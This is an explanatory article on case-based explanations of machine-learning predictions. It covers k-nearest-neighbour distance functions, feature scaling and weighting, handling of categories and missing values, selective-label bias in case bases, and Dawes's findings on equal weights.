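# Explaining a prediction by similar past cases, and whether to weight all features equally

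## What it means to explain a prediction by similar cases

Explanation by similar cases explains a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model by showing past cases that resemble the new one and what happened in them. The method belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. Researchers have tried it in areas including pneumonia risk, semiconductor yields and fraud alerts. A computer usually finds the similar cases with a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) search, which measures how far each stored case is from the new one and keeps the k closest. The cases a person sees therefore depend on how the search measures distance, and in particular on whether it weights every feature equally.

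Suppose a model estimates that a house will sell for €405,000. Beside the estimate, the screen shows three houses that have already sold:

| | Floor area | Rooms | Age | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House to be priced | 110 m² | 4 | 30 years | €405,000 (estimate) |
| House A | 116 m² | 4 | 38 years | €390,000 (sold) |
| House B | 122 m² | 4 | 30 years | €420,000 (sold) |
| House C | 110 m² | 5 | 30 years | €410,000 (sold) |

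The house without a price is the query case. The computer picks similar cases from the case base, which is the set of stored sales. Each sale has a known outcome, here the price paid. The number of cases shown is k, which is three in this example. The computer picks them using a distance function, a formula that turns the differences between two houses into one number. A smaller number means the houses are more similar.

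The usual choice is the weighted Euclidean distance between the query case q and a stored case x:

d(q, x) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ (qⱼ − xⱼ)² )

Here qⱼ and xⱼ are the two cases' values on feature j, and wⱼ is the feature's weight. The computer squares the difference on each feature, multiplies it by the weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. Equal weighting sets every wⱼ to 1. Any other shared value would scale all the distances equally, so the order of the cases would stay the same. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real training examples, lists this unweighted form among the simplest measures of similarity.

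The features need a common scale before their differences can be combined, and there is more than one way to choose that scale. Suppose one unit stands for 20 m² of floor area, one room, or 20 years of age. House A then differs from the query by 0.3 units in area and 0.4 in age, so with equal weights its distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. House B differs only in area, by 0.6, and House C only in rooms, by 1, so House A is the closest match. If age instead has a weight of 4 and the other weights stay at 1, House A's distance rises to √(0.09 + 4 × 0.16), or about 0.85, while House B's stays at 0.6, which makes House B the closest match. A buyer who sees only the nearest house would then see a sale at €420,000 instead of €390,000, though neither the houses nor the estimate has changed.

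The power to which a distance formula raises each difference can the change the order of the cases, just as the weights can. In *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, Cunningham and Delany (2020) start from a weighted sum of plain differences and treat it as part of the same family as the Euclidean distance, which squares them. A higher power gives more influence to the features on which two cases differ most. In their example, the point (1,1) is 4 away from (5,1) whatever the power, but its distance from (4,4) is 6 with plain differences, 4.24 with squares and 3.78 with cubes. (5,1) is therefore the nearer point with plain differences or squares, and (4,4) is nearer with cubes. Even when all features are treated alike, the choice of power affects whether one large difference counts for more than two moderate ones.

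### Predicting from neighbours and explaining with them

People use the same search for two different jobs, and much confusion about these explanations comes from running the jobs together.

Cunningham and Delany describe k-NN classification in two stages, finding the nearest neighbours and then using them to determine the class. Their example plots cases by monthly salary and an amount, with k set to three. One query case has three neighbours of the same class, so it gets that class. Another has two neighbours of one class and one of the other, so the class can be decided by a simple majority vote or by a vote that gives nearer neighbours more weight. If the task is to predict a number, such as a price, k-NN can average the neighbours' values. Anyone who wants to know where a prediction came from can look at the neighbours, because it is computed only from them.

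Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, call such classifiers a workhorse of machine learning in science and industry. They still saw a need to explain them further, and rewrote them as neural networks so that existing techniques could trace a prediction back to the inputs. A list of neighbours doesn't show which features made them neighbours. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may conclude that the colour mattered when the model used the shape.

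In a post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, one model makes the prediction and a separate search then finds the neighbours. The house example is post hoc if the €405,000 came from a neural network. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) applies this approach to fraud detection, where experts process alerts raised by a model they cannot inspect. It compares several ways of retrieving similar cases, with and without feature weights.

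Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the term "twin-system" only when a neural network and a case-retrieval system run as separate modules on the same dataset, with the network making the predictions and the retrieval system explaining them. A description of what the network has learned, normally a set of feature weights, must also pass from the network into the k-NN search.

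An equally weighted search over the original features fails that last condition because the search uses nothing from the model. If one model predicts €405,000 for the house and another predicts €600,000, the search returns Houses A, B and C for both. The second user might well notice that the cases do not fit the estimate, which is useful, but neither user can learn from the cases how the model used floor area or age. Poché and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hanawa and others, make the general point that distance in the input space reveals more about the data than about the model's inner workings.

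Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Keane and Kenny, following earlier work on case-based explanation, distinguish between transparency, which means explaining how a system reached its answer, and justification, which means explaining why the answer is a good one. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make a related distinction between models that people can understand on their own and models that need a post-hoc technique to explain them. An estate agent who points to three comparable sales is justifying a price. The sales are evidence that the price is reasonable, even if she arrived at it in a quite different way.

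Much of the work on similar cases has aimed to justify predictions. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, aim to provide "supporting explanations" for models whose workings users cannot see. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, likewise present past examples to support a recommendation. They add that showing only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, since the user may not see why it is relevant.

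According to Keane and Kenny, the message of a twin-system is roughly that the model predicts this price because other houses with very similar features have prices close to it. That "because" is literally true for a k-NN predictor, but for a neural network it is true only to the extent that the search measures similarity as the network does. Critics of post-hoc explanation object that such accounts often misdescribe the model. "Comparable houses sold for about this much" is a more modest claim, and an equally weighted search can support it without any knowledge of the model, provided that the features and their scales suit the market.

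### How the method developed

Neighbour search is much older than its use in explaining neural networks. In *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges (1951) considered how to assign an observation to one of two populations without knowing the shape of either distribution. The usual method at the time assumed that both distributions were normal, with the same covariances, and estimated the rest from samples. Fix and Hodges feared that this would give very bad results where such assumptions were not even roughly correct. They proposed choosing a number k, taking a region around the new observation that holds k sample points in all, and comparing how many of those points come from each population. They proved that as the samples grow, and k grows with them but more slowly, the decisions come to agree with those of the best procedure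 available to someone who knew both distributions.

Their proof holds for any distance function that meets some mild conditions, as ordinary distance does, so with unlimited data many ways of weighting the features would lead to the same decisions. Real case bases are limited, and Fix and Hodges acknowledged that a theorem about unlimited data doesn't show how well a procedure works on smaller samples. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, again with unlimited data, a classifier that uses only the single nearest neighbour has an error rate at most twice the lowest that any classifier could reach. Neither result helps someone with a few thousand house sales decide how much the age of a house should count.

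A second line of work came from the study of human memory. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's research on how people are reminded of earlier situations, and name as the first such program CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by adapting the solution of an old one, and Aamodt and Plaza divide it into a cycle of four steps:

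1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the solution after testing it.
4. Retain whatever may be useful next time.

In one of their examples, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan after recalling a company that had been in similar trouble. In another, a patient reminds a physician of someone he treated two weeks before. They assume that important symptoms prompted the memory, "and not the patient's hair-color, say". With equal weighting, a hair-colour column in the patient records would count as much as any symptom. Some early systems addressed this problem. Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter's PROTOS, for example, gave features different degrees of importance for category membership.

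Aamodt and Plaza expected a typical case to have a richer internal structure than a row of feature values with a class label. They also expected the system to have general knowledge of its subject, and noted that methods without such knowledge need a relatively large number of cases to compensate. Explanations like the one for the house mostly lack both the richer structure and the general knowledge. They also use only the retrieve step of the cycle, since the model has already made the prediction.

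The idea of using retrieved cases to explain a different model took shape in two places in 1999. According to Keane and Kenny's history, Rich Caruana and colleagues, whom they place at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They proposed explaining a prediction by finding the past patients who produced the most similar activity in the network's hidden layer, the stage between its inputs and its output. Their paper gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users. In South Korea, Shin, Park and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology paired a neural network with a case-retrieval system on the same data, first for semiconductor yields and then on standard benchmark datasets. They said explicitly that the network was for accuracy and the cases were for explanation, and they weighted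 the search with values derived from the network. An Irish group that included Nugent and Cunningham took up a similar idea in the mid-2000s without citing the Korean work.

Keane and Kenny surveyed research on twin-systems. Between January and March 2019, they ran five Google Scholar searches and checked 1,102 results by title and abstract. They kept 379 papers for a closer look and read 90 in full. Only 34 described true twin-systems, covering 21 different systems. The research groups often didn't cite one another, and fewer than five of the papers adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model.

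The count of 21 is low partly because the definition is narrow. It covers only neural networks and leaves out the many systems in which a network works out feature weights and a k-NN search then makes the prediction. So the survey is weak evidence about how often people show similar cases beside a prediction, but much better evidence that the people who built these systems seldom tested them on users.

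Recent papers use neighbours in both ways. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) describes a network that learns feature weights and predicts from stored cases, so the most strongly activated cases also serve as the explanation. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) uses neighbours to explain predictions that another model has already made. A tree-based model flags transactions as fraudulent, and a k-NN search then returns the most similar known frauds and the most similar legitimate transactions. This is one of five types of explanation the paper compares.

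### Other explanations that use examples

Similar cases are easy to mix up with three other things that also go by the name of example-based explanation.

- A prototype represents a whole class or dataset, where a similar case belongs to the surroundings of one query; the network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), for instance, recognises a handwritten 3 by its likeness to a typical 3 that it has learned.
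- A generated counterfactual is an invented case, with inputs altered until the model's prediction changes, like the hypothetical loan applications in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), whereas a nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar stored case with a different outcome or prediction, is a real record.
- An influence function estimates how much each training case affected the model, and *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) uses estimates of this sort to rank a whole training set, in which a case can stand high without looking much like the query.

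## Preparing the case records and putting features on comparable scales

Before a search for similar cases, someone has to decide which past records it may return. A k-NN search always returns k neighbours, even if none is a good match, and the user sees whatever outcome is recorded for each. The features then need comparable scales, and choosing those scales also sets the features' weights.

### Which records go in

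Watson's lecture slides on case-based reasoning, *How to Build a CBR System*, use second-hand car prices as an example. He searches only on features that help to predict the price, such as manufacturer, engine size, body type and age. A photograph can stay in the record for the user to look at, but it is not used to calculate the distance between cases. He also leaves the model name out of the search because manufacturer, engine size and body type already provide the information it would give about price.

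Each case record should hold the values known at the time of the prediction. A loan record, for instance, should hold the number of missed payments as of the application date. If staff have updated the field since then, a defaulter's record will include payments missed on the loan itself, and hardly any new applicants will resemble it.

US mortgage appraisers choose comparable cases under written rules, and much of their practice also applies to a case base. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, calls for at least three closed sales in *Comparable Sales* (2025). Offers and current listings count only as supporting data, because the final sale price isn't known yet. An appraiser may not create a comparable by adding the price of vacant land to the contract price of a house. If sales data come from someone with a financial interest in the deal, the appraiser must verify them with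 someone who has none.

Recent cases may also not have an outcome yet. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans in Spain and counted a loan as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. By that definition, a loan made two months ago can't be bad yet, so a case base that lists it as good records an outcome nobody has observed. The same problem arises when a database labels a transaction legitimate by default and no investigator has looked at it. The outcome field needs a separate "unknown" value, and the search should skip records that have it.

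Leaving out cases with unknown outcomes can bias the case base, because outcomes are often unknown for a reason. Lenders don't find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid. In the Spanish data, 39% of the 39,579 accepted applications went bad. The lender had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected, and 66% of those went bad. A case base of accepted loans therefore makes applicants as a whole look much less risky than they are.

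How far this misleads a user depends on how the lender made its decisions. If the lender used only features that are in the records, accepted applicants with a given set of values should repay about as often as rejected ones with the same values would have. The problem is then that a risky applicant has few accepted loans nearby, so the search returns safer ones further away. The problem is worse if staff used information outside the records. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants whom staff reject because of a court judgment, although the scoring model would have accepted them. Even a very close neighbour can then be a poor guide, because that applicant passed a check that isn't included in the distance.

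Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) give a more extreme example from medicine in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would get a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Among untested patients, they scored only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. The two groups were scored on different outcomes, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. But models trained only on the kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

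The proposed explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with hidden disease among tested patients. Schubert and colleagues studied trained models, not retrieved cases, but a neighbour search over the same ECGs would have the same weakness. It could return several alarming cases for an untested patient with a normal ECG, even though this patient never had the warning signs that led doctors to test the others.

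*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where people observe outcomes only selectively, including child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. A lender could estimate what rejected applicants would have done, but Kozodoi and colleagues found that methods for doing this improved scoring models only modestly. In an explanation, an estimated outcome would also be made up, whereas the user expects to see what really happened. It seems better to state next to the cases that they come only from accepted applicants.

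Old records can mislead even when every entry in them is correct. In *Underutilization of Appraisal Time Adjustments* (2024), FHFA, the US housing-finance regulator, analysed a 5% sample of appraisals from mid-2018 to the end of 2021. The comparable sales were typically six months old, and prices were rising by 5% to 18% a year, so their prices would need adjusting by roughly 2.5% to 9%. At the top of that range, a house that sold for €390,000 six months ago would be worth about €425,000 today. Appraisers adjusted 13% of the comparables for time, but local price indexes suggested they should have adjusted 64%. The Appraisal Institute, the professional body for appraisers, disputed a later FHFA study on the same subject in *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024), accusing the agency of misrepresenting how appraisal works.

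The simplest remedy is a cut-off date. Fannie Mae normally expects sales from the last 12 months, but it accepts that a nine-month-old sale with a time adjustment may be better than a one-month-old sale that needs several other adjustments. Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) requires evidence for the decision whether or not to make a time adjustment. A retrieval system can apply a price index to each stored outcome before showing it, as long as the user can also see the original price and date.

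### One applicant, two nearest neighbours

Suppose the records are sound and a lender wants to explain a prediction about a loan applicant, Q. The case base in this invented example has three loans:

| | Income | Age | Missed payments | Outcome | Raw distance from Q | Standardised distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 40,000 | 30 | 0 | to be predicted | | |
| A | 40,500 | 50 | 2 | repaid | 500 | 2.83 |
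| B | 46,000 | 32 | 1 | defaulted | 6,000 | 1.06 |
| C | 48,000 | 45 | 0 | repaid | 8,000 | 1.55 |

On the raw numbers, the distance from Q to A is √(500² + 20² + 2²), or about 500. Income accounts for 250,000 of the 250,404 under the root. A is twenty years older than Q and has missed two payments, but these facts barely affect the distance, and A is the nearest case by a wide margin.

Income dominates the distances only because of its unit. If the lender records income in thousands, the distances become 20.1 for A, 6.4 for B and 17.0 for C. B is now nearest and A is farthest, and most of the distance to A and C comes from age.

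Standardisation removes this dependence on units. It subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which in this example is 20,000 for income, 10 for age and 1 for missed payments. The means cancel when the computer subtracts one case from another, so only the division affects the distance. A differs from Q by 0.025 standard deviations in income, 2 in age and 2 in missed payments, so its distance is √(0.025² + 2² + 2²) = 2.83. The differences for B are 0.3, 0.2 and 1, a distance of 1.06, and those for C are 0.4, 1.5 and 0, a distance of 1.55. The nearest case is now B, a default, instead of A, a repaid loan.

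The same thing happens with real measurements. *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, trains a 20-neighbour classifier on two properties of wine, hue and the amount of the amino acid proline. Proline values reach about 1,000 and hue values only about 10, so differences in proline mostly determine the unscaled distances, according to scikit-learn. After standardisation, the two features have about equal influence on which wines are chosen as neighbours.

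### Standardising is a form of weighting

Dividing a difference by the standard deviation sⱼ and then squaring it is the same as squaring the raw difference and multiplying by a weight:

((qⱼ − xⱼ) / sⱼ)² = (1 / sⱼ²) (qⱼ − xⱼ)²

So a standardised search with equal weights is equivalent to a search on the raw values with weights wⱼ = 1/sⱼ², one over the variance. For the loans, these weights are 1/400,000,000 for income, 1/100 for age and 1 for missed payments. A difference of one missed payment therefore counts as much as a difference of ten years in age or 20,000 in income. These equivalences depend only on how much the stored applicants vary, whether or not a loan officer would find them reasonable. If the lender takes on many retired customers and the standard deviation of age rises to 15, the weight of age falls from 1/100 to 1/225, even if age is still just as relevant to repayment.

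Standardisation makes each feature contribute equally, on average, to the squared distance between two records. If two records are drawn at random, their values for feature j each have variance sⱼ², so the squared difference between them is 2sⱼ² on average, and dividing by sⱼ² leaves 2. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024) note in *Unbiased mixed variables distance* that this holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With three features, a random pair has an average squared distance of 6, and each feature contributes 2 of it. Whether features that vary equally should also count equally is a separate question.

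### Min-max, robust and rank scaling

Many scaling methods do not use the standard deviation. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so every value lies between 0 and 1. Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. Rank scaling replaces each value with its position in the sorted list.

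These scaling methods react very differently to an outlier. Suppose 1,000 stored incomes run from 0 to 120,000, with a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, and someone adds an applicant whose income is recorded as 1,040,000, either correctly or because of an extra zero. With min-max scaling, the difference of 8,000 between Q and C shrinks from 0.067 to 0.008, so income has almost no effect on the search. The standard deviation rises to about 37,000, so the standardised difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.21. The interquartile range and the ranks barely change.

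Hennig (2019), in *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification on high dimensional data*, points out that scaling by a robust measure of spread leaves outliers in the data, where an extreme value can still outweigh every other feature in that record's distances. The interquartile range is also zero whenever more than three-quarters of the records share a value, as can easily happen with missed payments, and the program then has to divide by zero.

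Ranks avoid both problems but discard the size of the differences. They exaggerate differences where records are crowded together and shrink them in the tails. If incomes follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation above, the step from 40,000 to 48,000 covers about 16 percentile points, while the step from 90,000 to 98,000 covers less than half a point.

Skew matters even without a single freak value. van de Velden and colleagues simulated features of different shapes, scaled them, and measured the average absolute difference between two records. With 500 records they found:

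| Shape of the feature | Standardised | Min-max | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Uniform (flat) | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Strongly skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With min-max scaling, the two-peaked feature counts about five times as much as the skewed one. With robust scaling, the skewed feature counts three times as much as the two-peaked one. Standardisation comes closest to equal treatment, though the skewed feature still counts for less. Its average *squared* difference is 2, like all the others, but much of that comes from a few pairs with an extreme value, so the feature separates ordinary records less. Ranks would give an average difference of about 0.33 for any feature without ties, because they are evenly spaced. For incomes, you can also take logarithms before standardising. This pulls in the long tail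 and makes the step from 20,000 to 40,000 as large as the step from 40,000 to 80,000.

Tests on real data mostly favour scaling, with exceptions. In *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tried 12 scaling methods with 14 algorithms on 16 datasets. Standardisation raised k-NN's accuracy at identifying types of dry bean from 71% to 92%, but slightly lowered its accuracy at recognising letters, from 94.9% to 94.1%. It also reduced the share of variation that k-NN explained in the abalone data, from 0.516 to 0.466. For the strength of concrete, standardisation barely changed that share (from 0.677 to 0.671), while robust scaling raised it to 0.745. The tests used each algorithm's default settings, and small gaps like the one for letters probably mean little. *Mathematical Formulation and Comparative Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning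 Algorithms* (2026), on predicting which land suits maize, found a clearer loss: min-max scaling reduced k-NN's accuracy from 96.74% to 93.87%.

Scaling can hurt if the raw units give the useful features more weight. Hennig advises against standardising in engineering problems where high variance indicates signal and low variance is mostly noise. He reproduced the effect in simulations with 100 training records, 2,000 features and a classifier that used three neighbours. Unscaled data gave good results in one of the five setups, where 99% of the features were noise and the informative ones varied more, but scaling was clearly better in the other four.

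The usual standard deviation did not do especially well in those simulations either, and was hardly ever among the best methods. A "boxplot transformation" that Hennig proposes was often among the best. It scales the middle half of the values linearly and pulls outliers in towards the rest. A table of loans has far more records than features, so the ranking may not carry over, but it is a reason to try other methods besides the default.

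### Categories and missing values

A feature such as home ownership has categories instead of numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category a column, with 1 for records that belong to it and 0 for the rest. Two applicants in different categories then differ in two columns.

If the program then standardises those columns, each has an average squared difference of 2, the same as income. A field with nine categories therefore contributes 18, nine times as much as income, only because it takes up nine columns. Van de Velden and colleagues saw this imbalance in data on 408 footballers, with seven numerical fields and seven categorical ones, including a playing position with 25 categories. When they standardised everything and used Euclidean distance, the categorical fields contributed much more than the numerical ones.

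Rare categories cause a different problem, because standardizing makes a mismatch on them count for more. If a share p of the records has a 1 in some column, the column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). At 50% prevalence this is 0.5, so a mismatch between 0 and 1 is 2 standard deviations. At 1% it is about 0.1, so the same mismatch is about 10 standard deviations. The two mismatches add 4 and about 101 to the squared distance.

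The averages are still equal. Two random records differ on the 50% column half the time, and half of 4 is 2. They differ on the 1% column 1.98% of the time, and 1.98% of 101 is also 2. But a neighbour search uses the distances between individual records, and in the loan example a single mismatch on the 1% column would outweigh a difference of ten missed payments. If the query has the rare value and the case base has 1,000 loans, the search will rank the ten or so loans that share that value first, almost regardless of their income or age. This can matter a good deal when the column marks a minority group.

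One option is to leave 0/1 columns unscaled, or to scale all of a field's columns by the same factor. Christian Hennig and Tim Liao proposed such a factor in 2013. In tests by van de Velden and colleagues, it overcorrected when combined with Euclidean distance, so the numerical features dominated instead.

Gower's coefficient, which John Gower published in 1971, handles mixed data without one-hot columns. For a number, it divides the absolute difference by the feature's range. For a category, it counts 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The distance is the average over all features. Gower made an exception for yes/no features where only "yes" is informative, so two records that both lack a rare condition are not treated as more similar because of it.

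The result always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to read, but it gives categories more weight than numbers. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that the difference between two categories is always 0 or 1, while differences between numbers mostly fall in between. The average difference is 0.8 for a field with five equally common categories and about 0.19 for a numeric field with a bell-shaped distribution, as in the table above, so the category field counts roughly four times as much.

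van de Velden and colleagues correct this by dividing each feature's difference by its average over all pairs. Every feature then contributes 1 on average, whatever its type. For rare categories, though, the correction makes matters worse. A mismatch on a 1% yes/no feature would count as 1/0.0198, or about 50, against 2 for a feature split evenly. They make no claim that their distance is optimal, and say that a feature known to matter more should count for more.

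All these methods treat any two different categories as equally far apart. A person who knows the subject can improve on this by setting the similarity of each pair in a table. In Watson's table for car bodies, a four-door saloon is half similar to a three-door coupé, and a two-door sports car is similar to nothing else. He also allows similarity to depend on direction, since a buyer may regard a larger engine than requested as a perfect match. Such tables take work, and he admits that he could not produce one for colour.

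When a value is missing, Gower's method skips that feature and averages over the rest, which favours incomplete records. For example, a fourth loan, D, with an income of 40,000 and nothing entered for age or missed payments would have a distance of zero from Q and rank ahead of all three complete records. Requiring a minimum number of shared features prevents the most extreme cases.

Filling the gap with the feature's mean also makes a record look too close. After standardisation, the squared difference between a random record's value and the mean is 1 on average, compared with 2 between two random records. An extra column can mark which values were missing, but if gaps are rare, it has the problem already described for rare 0/1 columns. Whichever method the designer picks, the screen should show the value as missing and not present the filled-in number as a fact about a past customer.

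### Manhattan and Mahalanobis distance

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares. For the standardised loans, it gives 4.03 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.9 for C. The order is the same as before, but C's distance is now relatively closer to B's, because squaring had given more weight to C's one large difference, in age.

Manhattan distance is also easier to explain, since the parts add up to the whole. Missed payments account for 1.0 of the 1.5 between Q and B, or two-thirds. With Euclidean distance, the parts add up only before the square root is taken, and missed payments make up 88% of that sum. Manhattan distance was also the best choice in nearly every comparison in Hennig's simulations, often by a large margin. However, dividing by the standard deviation equalises squared differences, and the absolute differences used in Manhattan distance can still vary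 with the shape of a feature's distribution.

None of the distances so far takes account of features that move together. Large houses tend to have many rooms, so a house that is larger than the query in both respects gets penalised twice for what is basically one difference. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each feature and how each pair of features varies together:

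d(q, x) = √( (q − x)ᵀ S⁻¹ (q − x) )

With two standardised features that have a correlation of r, and differences a and b between the two cases, this becomes:

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9. A house that exceeds the query by one standard deviation on both features has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03 from it, compared with a standardised Euclidean distance of 1.41. A house that is one standard deviation above the query in floor area but one below it in number of rooms has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47, because that combination is unusual. If all correlations are zero, the two distance measures are the same.

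Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by units, so the features don't need to be scaled first. But it magnifies differences in directions where the data hardly vary, and some of those differences may be only measurement error. It is no use when there are almost as many features as records. Hennig cites a proof that once the number of features reaches the number of records minus one, every record is equally far from every other. It also isn't designed for categorical features. Because the features interact, there is no simple way to tell a user how much of the distance came from one of them, such as floor area.

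### Finding a scaling fault

A fault often shows in the retrieved cases. If the neighbours match the query almost exactly on one feature and differ widely on the rest, as A does on the raw numbers, that feature probably has too much influence. A more systematic check is to draw a few thousand random pairs from the case base and calculate each feature's share of the squared distance. Standardised numerical columns should have nearly equal shares. For a categorical field, adding up the shares of its columns shows the imbalance from one-hot encoding.

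A good second test is to change a feature's units. Converting income to thousands and rerunning the whole process, for example, should leave the neighbours the same. Another test is to delete the most extreme value of each feature and see whether many neighbours change. Van de Velden and colleagues leave out whole features one at a time and record how much the distances change.

Another fault arises when the program scales the query differently from the stored cases. Pinheiro and colleagues calculate the scaling from the training data alone and apply the same numbers to the test data. A retrieval system should likewise save the means and standard deviations of the case base and use them to scale every query. One way to test this is to submit a copy of a stored case as a query, which should return the original at a distance of zero.

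Finally, k-NN can be tested on held-back cases under each kind of scaling. A large gain in accuracy from scaling, as with the dry beans, suggests that the unscaled neighbours were poor matches. This problem may not be visible in the accuracy of the model that makes the real predictions. On the same beans, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 92% of the time with or without standardisation, so its accuracy would have looked normal even if an unscaled search had picked the wrong cases to explain its predictions.

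## Weighting all features equally

Once the features are on a common scale, the simplest choice is to leave every weight at 1. The search then treats a difference of one standard deviation as equally important for every feature. Equal weighting also assumes that the table contains the right features, since each one counts once and anything left out doesn't count.

The distance formula also assumes that a difference matters equally wherever it falls on the scale. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* gives the example of a decision tree whose first rule asks whether a transaction exceeds $10,000. The formula places transactions of $9,900 and $10,100 very close together if they match in every other way, but the tree sends them down different branches.

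Equal weighting also assumes that each feature matters separately from the rest. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) objects that one feature may matter more or less depending on the value of another, and that some features may matter more than others overall. He concludes that default measures such as Euclidean distance typically don't capture similarity meaningfully. Unequal weights would account for differences in importance, but using the same weights for every query would still ignore thresholds and interactions.

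### Reasons to keep the weights equal

Weighting all features equally requires no outcome data and no access to the model. A lender that buys its risk scores from an outside supplier may see only the scores, and a new lender may have too few defaults to estimate weights. Both can still search for similar cases using equal weights, although they need recorded outcomes to show beside the cases.

With equal weights, the similar cases also stay the same when the model changes, and differ only if the records or the scaling change. If the weights came from a model that the lender retrains every month, an applicant could get one set of similar cases in March and another in April, with no change in the applicant or the case base.

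The method is easy to describe and check. An auditor with the loan records could reproduce the distances in a spreadsheet. Hüllermeier has doubts about Euclidean distance, but he accepts that a better measure may be too complex for users to see why two cases count as similar, and that they would then be unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of the other.

Perhaps the best argument for equal weights is that the cases then provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a fault makes the lender's model ignore missed payments. A search that takes its weights from the model will ignore them too, so it may match an applicant who missed three payments with people who missed none and repaid their loans, and a low risk score will look justified. An equally weighted search is more likely to return people who had also missed payments. If most of them defaulted, the loan officer has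 a reason to question the score.

### What Dawes found about equal weights

There is also a statistical argument for equal weights, because estimated weights can fit chance patterns in a sample. The best-known evidence comes from psychology, where *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining test scores and similar measures into a prediction. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit the outcome, as regression does, while an "improper" one uses weights obtained some other way, such as equal weights on standardised measures.

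The results below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The regression figures come from cross-validation, which tests the weights on cases not used to estimate them.

| What was predicted | Data | Human judges | Regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
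| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Equal weights gave more accurate predictions than the judges in every comparison, and more accurate predictions than regression in two. Regression was more accurate for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 patients for each score. The grade data had nine students per measure. According to Dawes, regression can need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it predicts new cases better than equal weights.

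Equal weights did well because a linear prediction changes little when its weights change. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. When the predictors are positively correlated, the two sums agree even more closely.

The result depends on several conditions. Dawes says that adding up measures without standardising them first would be nonsensical. Someone must also know in advance whether a higher value of each predictor points to a higher or lower outcome, and that direction must hold whatever values the other predictors take. Above all, people who know the subject must choose the predictors, so the result does not support giving equal weight to whatever columns a database happens to have. Daniel Kahneman's later summary, quoted in Cook's *Robustness of equal weights* (2013), likewise starts from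 scores that have "some validity for predicting the outcome".

Only part of the finding applies to retrieval. In a linear score, a good value on one feature can make up for a bad value on another, so an applicant with a higher income and one more missed payment than Q might get the same risk score as Q. In a distance, both differences make the applicant a less similar match.

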